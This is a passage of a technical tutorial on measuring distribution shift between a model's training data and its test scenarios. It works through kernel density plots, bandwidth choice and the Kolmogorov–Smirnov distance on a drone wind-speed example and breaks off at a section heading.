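# Measuring distribution shift between training data and test scenarios with density plots, Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Wasserstein distances

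## Training data, test scenarios and the operating domain

Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution of a machine-learning model's training data and that of the data it is later used on. Training fits the model to its training data but does little to constrain its behavior far from that data. Engineers who intend to rely on a model in some range of conditions therefore often compare the training data with the recorded or simulated test data before they look at any results. They mostly use three tools for this comparison. Kernel density plots draw each dataset as a smooth curve, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Wasserstein distances each reduce the difference between two datasets to a single number. Engineers usually apply these tools to one measured variable at a time, and often then rank test scenarios by their distance from the training data.

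### What a test score covers

A test score is an average over the conditions of the test. If ℓ(x) is the model's typical error in condition x, and p(x) is the share of the test spent in that condition, then

score = Σ ℓ(x) p(x),

with the sum running over all conditions in the test. The same model can therefore earn very different scores. Suppose a delivery drone misses its landing pad by 0.2 m on average in light wind and by 1.5 m in strong wind. Nine flights in light wind and one in strong wind give a mean miss of 0.33 m. Five of each give 0.85 m. A test without any strong wind gives 0.2 m, and a thousand more flights in light wind would only make that 0.2 more precise.

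Developers usually hold back a random part of their data for testing. This does not solve the problem, because the held-back data come from the same conditions as the training data. EASA's *Concept Paper*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning, defines a model as generalising if it performs well on unseen data "from the same distribution as the training data set". A model can generalise in this sense and still perform badly on data from a different distribution.

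Tonguz and Taschin (2025), in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, trained a traffic-light controller in simulation on one hour of real vehicle counts, from 7 to 8 a.m. on a Tuesday, at an intersection in Orem, Utah. They then tested it on that hour and on three later hours of the same day. The score from the first hour measures how well the controller handles the morning mix of through and turning traffic. How well that score predicts performance at 5 p.m. depends on how much the mix has changed and how sensitive the controller is to the change.

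A model's score on a test scenario is hard to interpret without first comparing the scenario with the training data. If the scenario nearly repeats the training data, a good score is weak evidence of how the model will perform in new conditions. A bad score may call for more training data if many of the conditions are unfamiliar, but suggests a fault in the model or the training if they are familiar.

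### Four small datasets and the terms for describing them

The drone is the example throughout. A developer has trained its flight controller on five wind-speed readings, in metres per second, and has three test scenarios with five readings each.

| Dataset | Wind readings (m/s) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Scenario A | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Scenario B | 2, 3, 4, 5, 16 | 6 | 4 |
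| Scenario C | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6 | 6 |

Five readings are far too few for a real assessment, but they let a reader check every later calculation by hand. Scenario A adds 1 m/s to each training reading, and C adds 2 m/s. B changes only one training reading, from 6 to 16 m/s. B has the same mean as C and the same median as the training data, which is one reason to compare whole distributions instead of averages.

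A *feature* is one measured input variable. Wind speed is a feature of the drone's data, and payload could be another. A *distribution* assigns probabilities to the values a feature can take, for example a 70% chance of wind below 5 m/s on a given route. The developer can't observe a distribution directly and has only a *sample*, a finite set of values from it, such as the five training readings. Every distance in the following sections is calculated from samples, so it reflects the difference between the underlying distributions only as well as the samples represent them.

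A *marginal distribution* describes one of several features on its own, such as how often the wind exceeds 5 m/s regardless of the drone's load. The *joint distribution* describes all the features together, including how they depend on one another, such as how often the wind exceeds 5 m/s while the drone carries more than 2 kg. The joint distribution determines every marginal, but different joint distributions can have the same marginals. For example, if half the flights had strong wind and half had heavy loads, the windy flights may or may not be the heavily loaded ones.

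The *support* of a distribution is the region of values where it has any probability. If the wind on the training route never exceeds 10 m/s, then 16 m/s lies outside the support. The five training readings, which run from 2 to 6 m/s, show that the distribution has support near those values, but they cannot establish that 16 m/s lies outside it. A route with a 16 m/s gust once a month could easily produce five calm readings.

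The *empirical distribution function* gives, for each value x, the fraction of a sample that is at most x. For n readings,

F(x) = (number of readings ≤ x) / n.

For the training data, F(4) = 3/5 = 0.6, because three of the five readings (2, 3 and 4) are at most 4. The function is 0 below 2, rises by 0.2 at each reading and stays at 1 from 6 onwards. As a sample of independent readings grows, its empirical distribution function converges to the underlying distribution function, whatever the shape of that function.

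Some of the tools come with a statistical test of a *null hypothesis*, the claim that the test is meant to refute. Here the null hypothesis is that the training readings and the scenario readings come from the same distribution. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, frame the monitoring of medical models as this kind of test, with data from before and after deployment as the two samples.

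A *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose the five readings in a further scenario all exceeded every training reading. Under the null hypothesis, with no ties, all 252 ways of dividing ten ranked readings into two groups of five are equally likely, and only one gives the scenario the five highest readings. A test only for stronger wind therefore gives a p-value of 1/252, or about 0.004.

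A p-value of 0.004 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 0.4% chance of being true, and it does not measure the size of the shift. The calculation assumes that the readings are independent. Wind readings taken one second apart on a single flight are nearly identical, so a test that treats them as independent will return p-values that are too small.

### Three kinds of shift

Most machine-learning problems involve inputs X and correct outputs Y, often called labels. For the drone, X could be the wind speed and Y the motor power that holds the drone in place. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on models that track what students know, sorts the possible shifts by splitting the joint distribution of inputs and outputs in two ways:

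P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y).

Here P(Y | X) is the distribution of the correct output for a given input, and P(X | Y) is the distribution of inputs for a given correct output.

In *covariate shift*, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, if the drone moves to a windier town, resisting a 5 m/s wind still takes the same motor power. In *label shift*, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. Dolin and colleagues give the example of flu, which becomes more common in season while its symptoms (by assumption) stay the same. In *concept drift*, also called concept shift, P(Y | X) itself changes. If the operator fits new propellers, the motor power needed at 5 m/s changes even though the wind has not.

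Papers define these types of shift differently. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines label shift as a change in P(Y) with P(Y | X) held fixed, whereas the usual definition holds P(X | Y) fixed. Under the paper's definition, P(Y) can change only if P(X) changes too, so label shift is a consequence of covariate shift. The same paper counts any change in P(Y | X) as concept shift, while Dolin and colleagues use the term concept drift only when P(X) stays the same. In practice, P(X) and P(Y | X) can change at the same time.

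The diagnostics in this field compare only inputs, and covariate shift is the only kind of shift defined as a change in the inputs. Label shift usually changes the inputs too, but in a way that is ambiguous. Suppose 80% of flu patients and 10% of other patients have a fever. If flu rises from 5% to 20% of all patients, the share with a fever rises from 13.5% to 24%. Someone who sees only the fever figures might reasonably call this covariate shift. But the relation that a diagnostic model learned no longer holds, because the chance that a patient with a fever has flu has risen from about 30% to about 67%, and the input data don't show this rise.

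A change in P(Y | X) alone does not affect the distribution of the inputs. Detecting it requires correct outputs from the new conditions, which Dolin and colleagues note are often late, expensive or unavailable. They also point out that the usual test for covariate shift assumes P(Y | X) is unchanged, which people can rarely verify without testing it separately. So even when a comparison of inputs finds a difference, calling that difference a covariate shift is partly an assumption.

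The usual definitions of a changed relation do not work where the supports of the two distributions differ. Scenario B, for example, contains a wind reading of 16 m/s. If the training distribution gives no probability to that region, training provides no relation between wind and motor power at 16 m/s to compare against. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) replaces the usual definitions with ones that compare pairs of inputs, one from each distribution, which need not be equal.

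### The operating domain and the scenario

Somebody has to decide which conditions should matter and write them down. The *operational design domain* (ODD), or operating domain, is the stated set of conditions under which a system is meant to work. The term comes from the car industry. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function", including environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions. For the drone, it might consist of a maximum wind speed, a maximum payload and a ban on night flights.

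Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, distinguish an operating domain's parameters and their ranges from the relations among the parameters, such as the way a car's speed limits how tightly it can turn. These relations rule out some combinations of values, so the domain is often only part of the box defined by the ranges. EASA's definition also includes the distribution of the parameters, so two domains with identical ranges can still differ in which conditions are common or rare.

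Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, use an imagined aircraft take-off system to show how data and domain shape each other. The system's domain covers speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There are too few take-offs from below sea level to train on, so the designers restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above, and the rest of the system has to handle the lower ones. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off. If nobody considered them when writing the specification, it gives a limit of Mach 0.4 when the actual operating domain reaches Mach 0.5.

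The description of a domain can also omit a parameter. Kaakai and colleagues use the word *novelty* for data that fall inside the domain as described but would fall outside it if the description were complete. For example, a drone with ice on its rotors may fly in a 4 m/s wind, which is well within the training range. If the features don't include temperature and icing, no comparison of wind readings will show anything unusual about the flight.

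A *scenario* is a defined test situation. The Commission's regulation describes it as "a sequence or combination of situations" for assessing a system's safety requirements. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended three neighbouring definitions but did not change those of the operating domain and the scenario. Christensen and colleagues treat a scenario as a selection from the domain's parameter ranges. For example, they translate "at night in rainy weather" into a time between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. with precipitation and cloud cover above zero. Each of their scenarios is a series of snapshots, each with one value for every parameter. Tonguz and Taschin's scenarios are hour-long periods, each with a particular flow of vehicles for every movement through the intersection.

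The comparisons in the following sections reduce each scenario to a sample of feature values recorded or simulated in it, which discards the order of events. Scenario B gives the same sample whether the 16 m/s gust arrives while the drone is cruising or in the last second before landing, although a pilot would consider these different tests.

### The two questions

One use of these diagnostics is to check whether the training data cover the operating domain. *Coverage*, the extent to which data reach every part of the domain, differs from *representativeness*, the extent to which conditions occur in the data as often as they do in operation. A dataset with one flight at every permitted wind speed would cover the wind range but would not resemble any actual week of deliveries. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen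 and colleagues, 2026) examines whether test scenarios cover the domain in aviation, where the regulator wants evidence that no critical gap remains inside the stated boundaries.

The other question is which test scenarios lie furthest from the training data. Engineers ask it when they have more scenarios than they have time to study, or when they want to know which scores to treat with the most caution. For the drone, it means ranking A, B and C, and the ranking is not obvious. Four of B's five readings also occur in the training data, but the fifth is far above every training reading. C stays within 2 m/s of the highest training reading but is windier throughout.

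## Kernel density plots and what they can hide

A *kernel density estimate* (KDE) turns a sample into a smooth curve by placing a small bump on each data point and averaging the bumps. The curve is high where data points lie close together, and the area under it between two values estimates the probability of a reading between them. A histogram also estimates density, but its shape depends on where the bins start, a choice that a KDE avoids because it has no bins. Silverman (1986), in *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis*, shows two histograms of the same geyser eruptions, with equal bin widths but different starting points, that could give a reader different impressions of the two peaks.

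### Building a curve by hand

For readings x₁, …, xₙ, the height of the curve at x is

f̂(x) = (1 / (n h)) Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h).

Here K is the *kernel*, the shape of each bump, and h is the *bandwidth*, which sets how wide each bump is. The area under K is 1, and dividing by n and h keeps the area under the whole curve at 1. Most software uses the Gaussian kernel, K(u) = exp(−u²/2) / √(2π), for which h is the standard deviation of each bump.

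Take the drone's training readings of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 m/s, with h = 1. A Gaussian bump has a height of 0.399 at its centre, 0.242 at a distance of 1 m/s, 0.054 at 2 and 0.004 at 3. At 4 m/s, one reading is at distance 0, two are at distance 1 and two at distance 2, so

f̂(4) = (0.399 + 2 × 0.242 + 2 × 0.054) / 5 = 0.198.

At 7 m/s the three nearest readings contribute 0.242, 0.054 and 0.004, which gives f̂(7) = 0.060. The training data has no readings above 6 m/s, so the curve is nonzero at 7 m/s only because the bumps of nearby readings spread that far.

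This spreading is usually an advantage. The empirical distribution function gives no probability to the gaps between neighbouring readings, but Shalizi (2024) points out in *Estimating Distributions and Densities* that new readings often fall there. However, spreading can also give probability to a gap that really is empty.

### Choosing the bandwidth

If h is too small, the curve has a separate spike for every few readings. If it is too large, real peaks merge. The errors of a KDE at a point x follow the same trade-off. For a Gaussian kernel and a large sample, the bias is about h² f″(x)/2, where f″ is the curvature of the true density f, and the variance is about 0.282 f(x)/(n h). Adding the squared bias to the variance and integrating over all x gives

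error ≈ 0.282/(n h) + (h⁴/4) ∫ f″(x)² dx.

As h grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The best h is proportional to n^(−1/5), so when the sample is 100 times larger, the best bandwidth is only about 2.5 times narrower.

This formula also explains why bandwidth matters more than kernel shape. Doubling the best bandwidth multiplies the error by 3.6, and halving it multiplies the error by 1.6. The kernel affects only the formula's constants. Replacing the Gaussian kernel with a flat box and readjusting the bandwidth raises the error by about 2%, although the curve then has visible steps.

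The best bandwidth depends on the curvature of the true density, which nobody knows. *Silverman's rule of thumb* starts from the curvature of a normal distribution, for which the best bandwidth is 1.06 σ n^(−1/5), with σ the standard deviation. Silverman then lowered the factor to reduce the risk of merging two peaks, and used the smaller of two measures of spread:

h = 0.9 × min(s, IQR/1.34) × n^(−1/5).

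Here s is the sample standard deviation and IQR is the interquartile range, the distance between the points that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the sample. For the training readings, s = 1.58 and IQR/1.34 = 2/1.34 = 1.49, so h = 0.9 × 1.49 × 0.725 = 0.97, close to the value of 1 used above.

*Leave-one-out cross-validation* does not assume a normal shape. The squared difference between the curve and the true density, integrated over x, is ∫f̂² − 2∫f̂f + ∫f². The last term does not depend on h. The integral in the middle term is the average height of the curve at new readings from the true distribution, and the method estimates it by removing each reading in turn and measuring the height at that reading of the curve built from the others, f̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ). It then picks the h that minimises

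score(h) = ∫ f̂(x)² dx − (2/n) Σ f̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ).

Without the removal, every reading would sit under its own bump, and the score would always favour the narrowest possible bumps.

Cross-validation is erratic in practice and often gives too small a bandwidth. Sheather (2004), in *Density Estimation*, applied it to 500 simulated values from a standard normal distribution. The bandwidth with the lowest expected error was 0.315, but cross-validation gave 0.059, and the resulting curve had many false peaks. The Sheather–Jones method, which estimates the curvature from a preliminary curve and puts it into the formula for the best bandwidth, gave 0.277. But it tends to oversmooth densities whose curvature varies a lot from place to place. Sheather recommends always drawing several curves, with bandwidths on either side of a sensible central value.

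Most people who draw density plots accept their software's default bandwidth. Jones, Marron and Sheather (1996) argue in *A Brief Survey of Bandwidth Selection for Density Estimation* that non-experts need a default, and that choosing bandwidths by hand is impractical when an analysis needs many curves. Comparing twenty features across fifty scenarios is one such analysis.

### Reading two curves together

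Engineers compare a scenario with the training data by drawing both curves on the same axes. If the scenario's peak has shifted left or right, its typical conditions differ, as in scenario C, where every reading is 2 m/s higher. If the training curve has two peaks and the scenario curve has one, the scenario leaves out one kind of condition. If the scenario curve falls more slowly at the edges, the scenario has more extreme values. The most worrying pattern for a model's user is a scenario curve that is noticeably above zero where the training curve is close to zero, because the model will be working in conditions that were rare in its training data.

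Silverman reproduces a medical example of this kind of reading. Researchers compared a cell count in 95 infants who had died suddenly without explanation with the same count in 76 infants who had died of known causes. From the two curves they tentatively concluded that perhaps a quarter to a third of the unexplained deaths came from a group with unusually high counts, while the rest resembled the controls. Comparing averages would have shown only that counts were somewhat higher among the unexplained deaths. Silverman treats the conclusion as a reason for further clinical work, and two curves alone can support little more than that.

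The *overlap area* turns the picture into a number. It is the area under whichever curve is lower at each point:

overlap = ∫ min(f̂, ĝ) dx = 1 − ½ ∫ |f̂ − ĝ| dx,

where f̂ is the training curve and ĝ the scenario curve. Identical curves have an overlap of 1 and fully separate ones have 0. One minus the overlap is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two curves give to any set of values. For scenario C with h = 1 it is 0.39, because the training curve has 70% of its area below 5 m/s and C's curve has 30%, with rounding.

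| Scenario | Overlap with training, h = 1 | Overlap with training, h = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A (all readings 1 m/s higher) | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| B (one reading moved from 6 to 16 m/s) | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| C (all readings 2 m/s higher) | 0.61 | 0.76 |

At h = 1 the overlap cannot distinguish a slight general increase in wind from a single violent gust. It measures how much of the area has moved but not how far, so B would still score 0.80 if the gust were 60 m/s. The overlap also depends on the bandwidth, so the figure means little unless the bandwidth is given. Widening the bandwidth raises C's overlap from 0.61 to 0.76 with no change in the data. If no two readings are equal, narrowing it far enough drives the overlap towards zero, even for two samples from the same distribution.

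### A gap that the curve fills in

Suppose the developer also records the air temperature on 100 training flights. Half took place on winter mornings at around 2 °C and half on spring afternoons at around 12 °C, and within each group the temperatures are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 °C. A test scenario takes place at 7 °C. The model has almost no training data near that temperature, but a check of the minimum and maximum would not detect this because 7 °C is well inside the training range.

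Silverman's rule needs a measure of spread. The standard deviation of all 100 values is about √(5² + 1²) = 5.1, because each group's centre lies 5 °C from the overall mean. The interquartile range is about 10, and 10/1.34 = 7.5, so the rule uses the smaller figure, 5.1. The bandwidth is then

h = 0.9 × 5.1 × 100^(−1/5) = 1.8.

*Bandwidth selection*, a chapter of an online textbook, applies the 1.06 version of the rule to 100 simulated values from a single normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and obtains a bandwidth of about 0.40. The temperatures within each group vary no more than those values, but the bandwidth for the temperatures is more than four times larger because their overall standard deviation of 5.1 mostly reflects the distance between the groups.

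Smoothing with a Gaussian bump of width h increases a normal group's standard deviation from 1 to √(1 + h²), on average over samples. At h = 1.8 that is about 2.1, so both groups spread into the middle. At 7 °C, which is 5 °C from either centre, the curve's height is 2 exp(−25 / (2(1 + h²))) times its peak, or about 11% of it.

| Bandwidth | Height at 7 °C, as a share of the peak | Area between 5 and 9 °C |
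|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (Silverman's rule) | 11% | 7.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.009% | 0.4% |
| True distribution | 0.0007% | 0.13% |

The first curve still has two peaks, but a reader would conclude from it that about 7 of the 100 flights took place between 5 and 9 °C. Under the true distribution, only about 1 flight in 740 would fall in that range. At a bandwidth of 0.5, the curve is close to zero at 7 °C, and the gap is obvious.

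Choosing the bandwidth by cross-validation would usually reveal the gap. Averaged over many such samples, the cross-validation score is lowest at a bandwidth near 0.5, where the expected error is less than a sixth of the error at 1.8. On a single sample, cross-validation might select a much smaller bandwidth, which would give each group several false peaks but still show the gap at 7 °C. For finding gaps in training data, a bandwidth that is too small is safer than one that is too large, although it also creates false gaps that someone has to check.

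A confidence interval does not help here. Chen (2017), in *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances*, gives a standard 95% interval for the height of the curve:

f̂(x) ± 1.96 √(0.282 f̂(x) / (n h)),

again for a Gaussian kernel. At 7 °C with h = 1.8, this runs from about 0.003 to 0.019, while the true density is about 0.0000015. The interval allows for the randomness of the sample but not for the bias from smoothing, a limitation that Chen points out and that is at its worst in this example.

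### Physical limits, sample sizes and tails

Wind speed and payload cannot be negative, but a bump placed near zero extends below it. With h = 1, a wind reading of 0.5 m/s has 31% of its bump below zero, so the curve is too low just above zero. If the true density is positive up to zero, the estimate at zero is about half the true value because only readings on one side contribute. *Adaptive Density Estimation on Bounded Domains* (2018) shows that the bias at the endpoint persists as the sample grows. For the drone, this bias would make calm conditions look rarer in the training data than they were.

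Cutting off the curve at zero leaves the area under it less than 1, and Silverman notes that even after rescaling, readings near zero get too little weight. Reflection works better. The analyst adds a mirror image of each reading on the other side of zero, builds the curve from the doubled dataset, then doubles its height above zero and discards the rest. This restores the lost area but forces the curve to be flat at zero. The analyst can also build the curve from the logarithms of the readings and convert back, which is the default in MathWorks' multivariate density function when the user declares the data positive. When Silverman tried this on the lengths of 86 spells of psychiatric treatment, it produced a large spike near zero. The method also fails for a reading of exactly zero, such as the payload of an empty drone.

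Density plots also hide sample size. Every curve has an area of 1, so a curve from 5 readings looks as solid as one from 50,000. Chen's interval for the density at 4 m/s, computed from the five training wind readings, is 0.198 ± 0.207, which is so wide that it rules out almost nothing. With 500 readings and the same height and bandwidth, it would be ± 0.021. Printing the sample sizes beside the curves takes less work than computing the interval and prevents the worst misreadings.

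Software also tends to choose a separate bandwidth for each sample, so two curves can differ because of the smoothing alone. The plain 1.06 s n^(−1/5) rule gives the training wind readings a bandwidth of 1.2 and scenario B a bandwidth of 4.4, because the single gust inflates B's standard deviation. B's curve at 10 m/s then reaches 46% of its peak height, although B has no reading between 5 and 16 m/s. Silverman's version of the rule gives both samples 0.97, since their interquartile ranges are equal. Cross-validation led to the same problem in Sheather's comparison of golfers' putting averages in 1980 and 2001, with 175 players in each year. It chose a bandwidth of 0.187 for 1980 and 0.061 for 2001. The resulting 2001 curve had at least three peaks, and Sheather considered it less reasonable than the smoother Sheather–Jones version. The remedy is to use one bandwidth for both curves, preferably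 the smaller of the two, and to repeat the plot at a few others.

Rare extremes are hard to see on an ordinary density plot. If 1% of a large scenario's readings lie close to 16 m/s and the main peak has a height of 0.2, then with a bandwidth of h = 1 the bump at 16 is at most 0.004 high, or 2 mm on a plot 10 cm tall. Yet extremes can matter most, as in Silverman's example of a density curve for the height of a steel surface, measured at about 15,000 points. Engineers care about both tails of that curve because high points touch other surfaces and cracks can start in the hollows.

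A logarithmic vertical axis makes such a bump easy to see, but it also magnifies the ends of the curve, where it extends past the data and reflects only the kernel's shape. *Rug marks*, short ticks on the axis at each reading, show where the data stop. Some methods use a wider kernel where readings are sparse, which removes the false ripples that a fixed bandwidth often leaves in a long tail.

Two other plots avoid smoothing. The empirical distribution function has no bandwidth, and it is flat wherever the data has a gap. In the temperature example, it would stay at 0.5 from a little above 4 °C to a little below 10 °C. A *quantile-quantile plot* sorts both samples and plots matching values against each other, so identical samples fall on the diagonal. For scenario B, the first four points lie on the diagonal and the fifth is 10 m/s above it. For scenario C, all five lie 2 m/s above it. The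 plot therefore distinguishes the two scenarios, which their means and their density curves at a wide bandwidth would not.

### Adding more features

The formula extends to d features measured together. Each reading becomes a point in d dimensions, each bump spreads in every direction, and the divisor n h becomes n hᵈ. The bias is still proportional to h², but the variance is now proportional to 1/(n hᵈ), which grows quickly as h shrinks. The best bandwidth is proportional to n^(−1/(d+4)), and the integrated squared error then falls only as

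n^(−4/(d+4)).

Halving the error takes about 2.4 times as much data with one feature, 5.7 times as much with six, and 128 times as much with 24. *A quantile-copula approach to conditional density estimation* (2007) cites the result that no estimator can reduce the error at a faster rate if the analyst knows only that the density's second derivatives are bounded.

The cause is that data thin out as dimensions are added. If 100 readings spread evenly over the range of one feature, a window covering a tenth of that range holds about 10 of them. With two independent features, a square window a tenth as wide in each direction holds about one. With three, nine out of ten such windows are empty. The estimate has to use either very few readings or a window so wide that it no longer describes local conditions. Statisticians call this the *curse of dimensionality*. The teaching notes *The curse of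 dimensionality* work out how many readings it takes to match the accuracy of 100 readings of a single feature, ignoring differences in the constants:

| Features | Readings needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 251 |
| 3 | 631 |
| 4 | 1,585 |
| 6 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 63,096 |

Adding features increases the required sample size more when the target accuracy is higher. By the same formula, matching the accuracy of 1,000 readings of one feature would take nearly 16 million readings of eight features. These figures depend on how error is measured. *Feasibility of Multivariate Density Estimates* (1991) finds that substantially smaller samples are enough when using absolute error instead of squared error, and argues against dismissing kernel methods beyond a few dimensions.

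In practice, people reduce a large set of features to a smaller one before estimating its density. *Scenario parameter generation method and scenario representativeness metric for scenario-based assessment* (de Gelder, Hof et al., 2022) starts with many values for each recorded driving scenario, including vehicle speeds at successive moments. It combines these into a few variables that keep most of the variation, then fits a KDE to them with a bandwidth from leave-one-out cross-validation. *Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar et al., 2024) looks for images unlike a reference set. It calculates a few statistics for each image, such as whether it lies closer to a reference image than to its neighbours in the test set, and fits a KDE or a similar model to these statistics. Both approaches make the estimation feasible, but the density will not show differences that the reduced variables do not capture.

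## The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance and its test

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance* needs no bandwidth, because it compares two empirical distribution functions instead of two density curves. It is the largest vertical gap between the two functions:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)| over all x,

where F is the empirical distribution function of the training readings and G is that of the scenario. D is 0 when the two functions coincide and 1 when every reading in one sample lies below every reading in the other.

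### The largest gap between two step functions

Both functions are flat between readings, so it is enough to check the gap at each reading.

| Wind x (m/s) | Training | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
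| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **D from training** | | **0.2** | **0.2** | **0.4** |

A's function is one step below the training function from 2 m/s until 7 m/s. B's function matches the training function up to 5 m/s, then stays at 0.8 until the gust at 16 m/s. C's function is two steps below from 3 m/s until 7 m/s. Measured by D, C is therefore furthest from the training data, and A and B are equally far from it.

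For C, 40% of the training readings are at most 3 m/s and none of the scenario's are, and no other cut-off gives a larger difference. D is the largest difference in probability over sets of the form "everything up to x", while one minus the overlap area is the largest difference over any set of values. For the same two distributions, D therefore can't exceed one minus the overlap area, and it can be much smaller. An example is the 100 training flights at around 2 °C and 12 °C, compared with a scenario at 7 °C. Around 7 °C, the training data's cumulative distribution function stays at 0.5 while the scenario's rises from 0 to 1. D is therefore only 0.5, although the scenario has practically no temperature in common with the training data.

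Applying a strictly increasing function T to a feature does not change D. A reading is at most x exactly when T(reading) is at most T(x), so every fraction in the table stays the same and only the labels in the first column change. An engineer can convert wind speed to kilometres per hour, take its logarithm, or cube it (the power in wind grows with the cube of its speed) and get the same D. This makes values of D comparable between features with different units. However, D does not measure how far apart readings are, so D for B would be 0.2 whether the gust was 7 m/s or 60 m/s.

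### From a distance to a p-value

Two samples from the same distribution almost never have identical distribution functions, so some gap is expected. The KS test compares the observed D with the gaps that chance would produce. If the feature is continuous and the readings are independent, D depends only on the order of the training and scenario readings when they are sorted together, and under the null hypothesis every order is equally likely, whatever the underlying distribution. The same null distribution therefore applies to wind speed, payload and temperature.

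With five readings in each sample there are 252 orders, and counting them gives the whole null distribution.

| D at least | Orders out of 252 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 252 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 220 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 90 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.008 |

Scenario C has a p-value of 0.87, meaning that two samples of five from the same distribution would differ at least this much 87% of the time. A and B have p-values of 1. Some readings in the drone data are equal, but this doesn't change the results for these three scenarios. At the usual 5% level, the test can detect a difference between two samples of five only if they do not overlap.

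Counting becomes laborious as samples grow, but the null distribution approaches a fixed limit. For samples of n and m readings, let λ = D √(nm/(n+m)). For large samples,

p ≈ 2 (e^(−2λ²) − e^(−8λ²) + e^(−18λ²) − …).

Near the 5% level, all the terms after the first add up to less than one part in a million. Setting the first term equal to α and solving for D gives the critical value, above which the test rejects the null hypothesis at level α:

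D > c(α) √((n+m)/(nm)), with c(α) = √(−½ ln(α/2)).

For α = 0.05, c is 1.358. The approximation is tolerable even for scenario C, where it gives a p-value of 0.82 and the exact p-value is 0.87.

Software usually chooses between the two methods automatically. SciPy's *ks_2samp*, a function in a standard Python library, tries by default to compute an exact p-value if both samples have fewer than 10,000 readings and otherwise uses the large-sample formula. It also returns the reading where the gap is largest and indicates which of the two functions is higher there. These two outputs deserve more attention than they usually get, because an engineer can use them to see whether a shift consists of missing calm flights or extra windy ones.

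### Size of the difference and strength of the evidence

The critical value shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The last column below gives the difference in means at which D equals the critical value, for two normal distributions with the same standard deviation.

| Readings in each sample | 5% threshold for D | Equivalent shift in the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.49 standard deviations |
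| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.15 standard deviations |
| 100,000 | 0.0061 | 0.015 standard deviations |

With 100,000 readings in each sample, the test has at least an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.02 standard deviations, which gives an underlying D of about 0.008. If the drone's wind readings have a standard deviation of 1.58 m/s, as the five training readings do, this shift is 3 centimetres per second, too small to affect any flight controller. Scenario C is windier than the training data by 2 m/s, or about 1.3 standard deviations, but the test cannot detect this shift with five readings.

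A p-value therefore measures the strength of the evidence that some difference exists, but it is a poor measure of the size of that difference unless the sample size is fixed. Evidently AI's *Which test is the best?* (2022), an article from a company that makes monitoring software, shows this with three numerical features from public datasets. The company drew two equally large samples of each feature and raised the values in one by about 0.5%. It repeated this 100 times at each of several sample sizes from 1,000 to 1,000,000, and counted how often the KS test gave a p-value below 0.05. Above about 100,000 readings, the test detected even this small change. At 100,000 readings, p-values were close to zero for a 1% shift, and also for a shift of 5% or more in only a fifth of the readings. The threshold would differ for other features, because 0.5% of the mean can be a large or a small part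 of a standard deviation.

For large datasets, Evidently AI suggests running the test on a subsample. This stops the constant alarms, but only by discarding data until the test is weak enough, and the result then depends on an arbitrary subsample size. Reporting D is better. Galletti, Gutenbrunner and colleagues (2026) reported D in *A Shortcut to Statistically Steady-State Turbulence with Flow Matching*, where they compared simulations of plasma turbulence that started from machine-generated states with reference simulations. They had about 10,000 pooled values, and their p-values were too small for the computer to represent, so they could rank the methods by D but not by p-value.

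D should be reported with a margin of error. With probability at least 1 − a, an empirical distribution function based on n independent readings lies within √(ln(2/a)/(2n)) of the true function at every x. Applying this to both samples with a = 0.025 and adding the two margins gives a conservative 95% interval for the true D. With 1,000 readings in each sample, the total margin is 0.094, so an observed D of 0.40 gives an interval from about 0.31 to 0.49. With five readings in each, the margin is greater than 1, so C's D of 0.4 is compatible with any true distance.

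D also tends to be larger for small samples. Two samples from the same distribution have an average D of about 0.12 with 100 readings each and 0.04 with 1,000 each. A short scenario can therefore look further from the training data than a long one merely because it has fewer readings.

### Ties, categories and cycles

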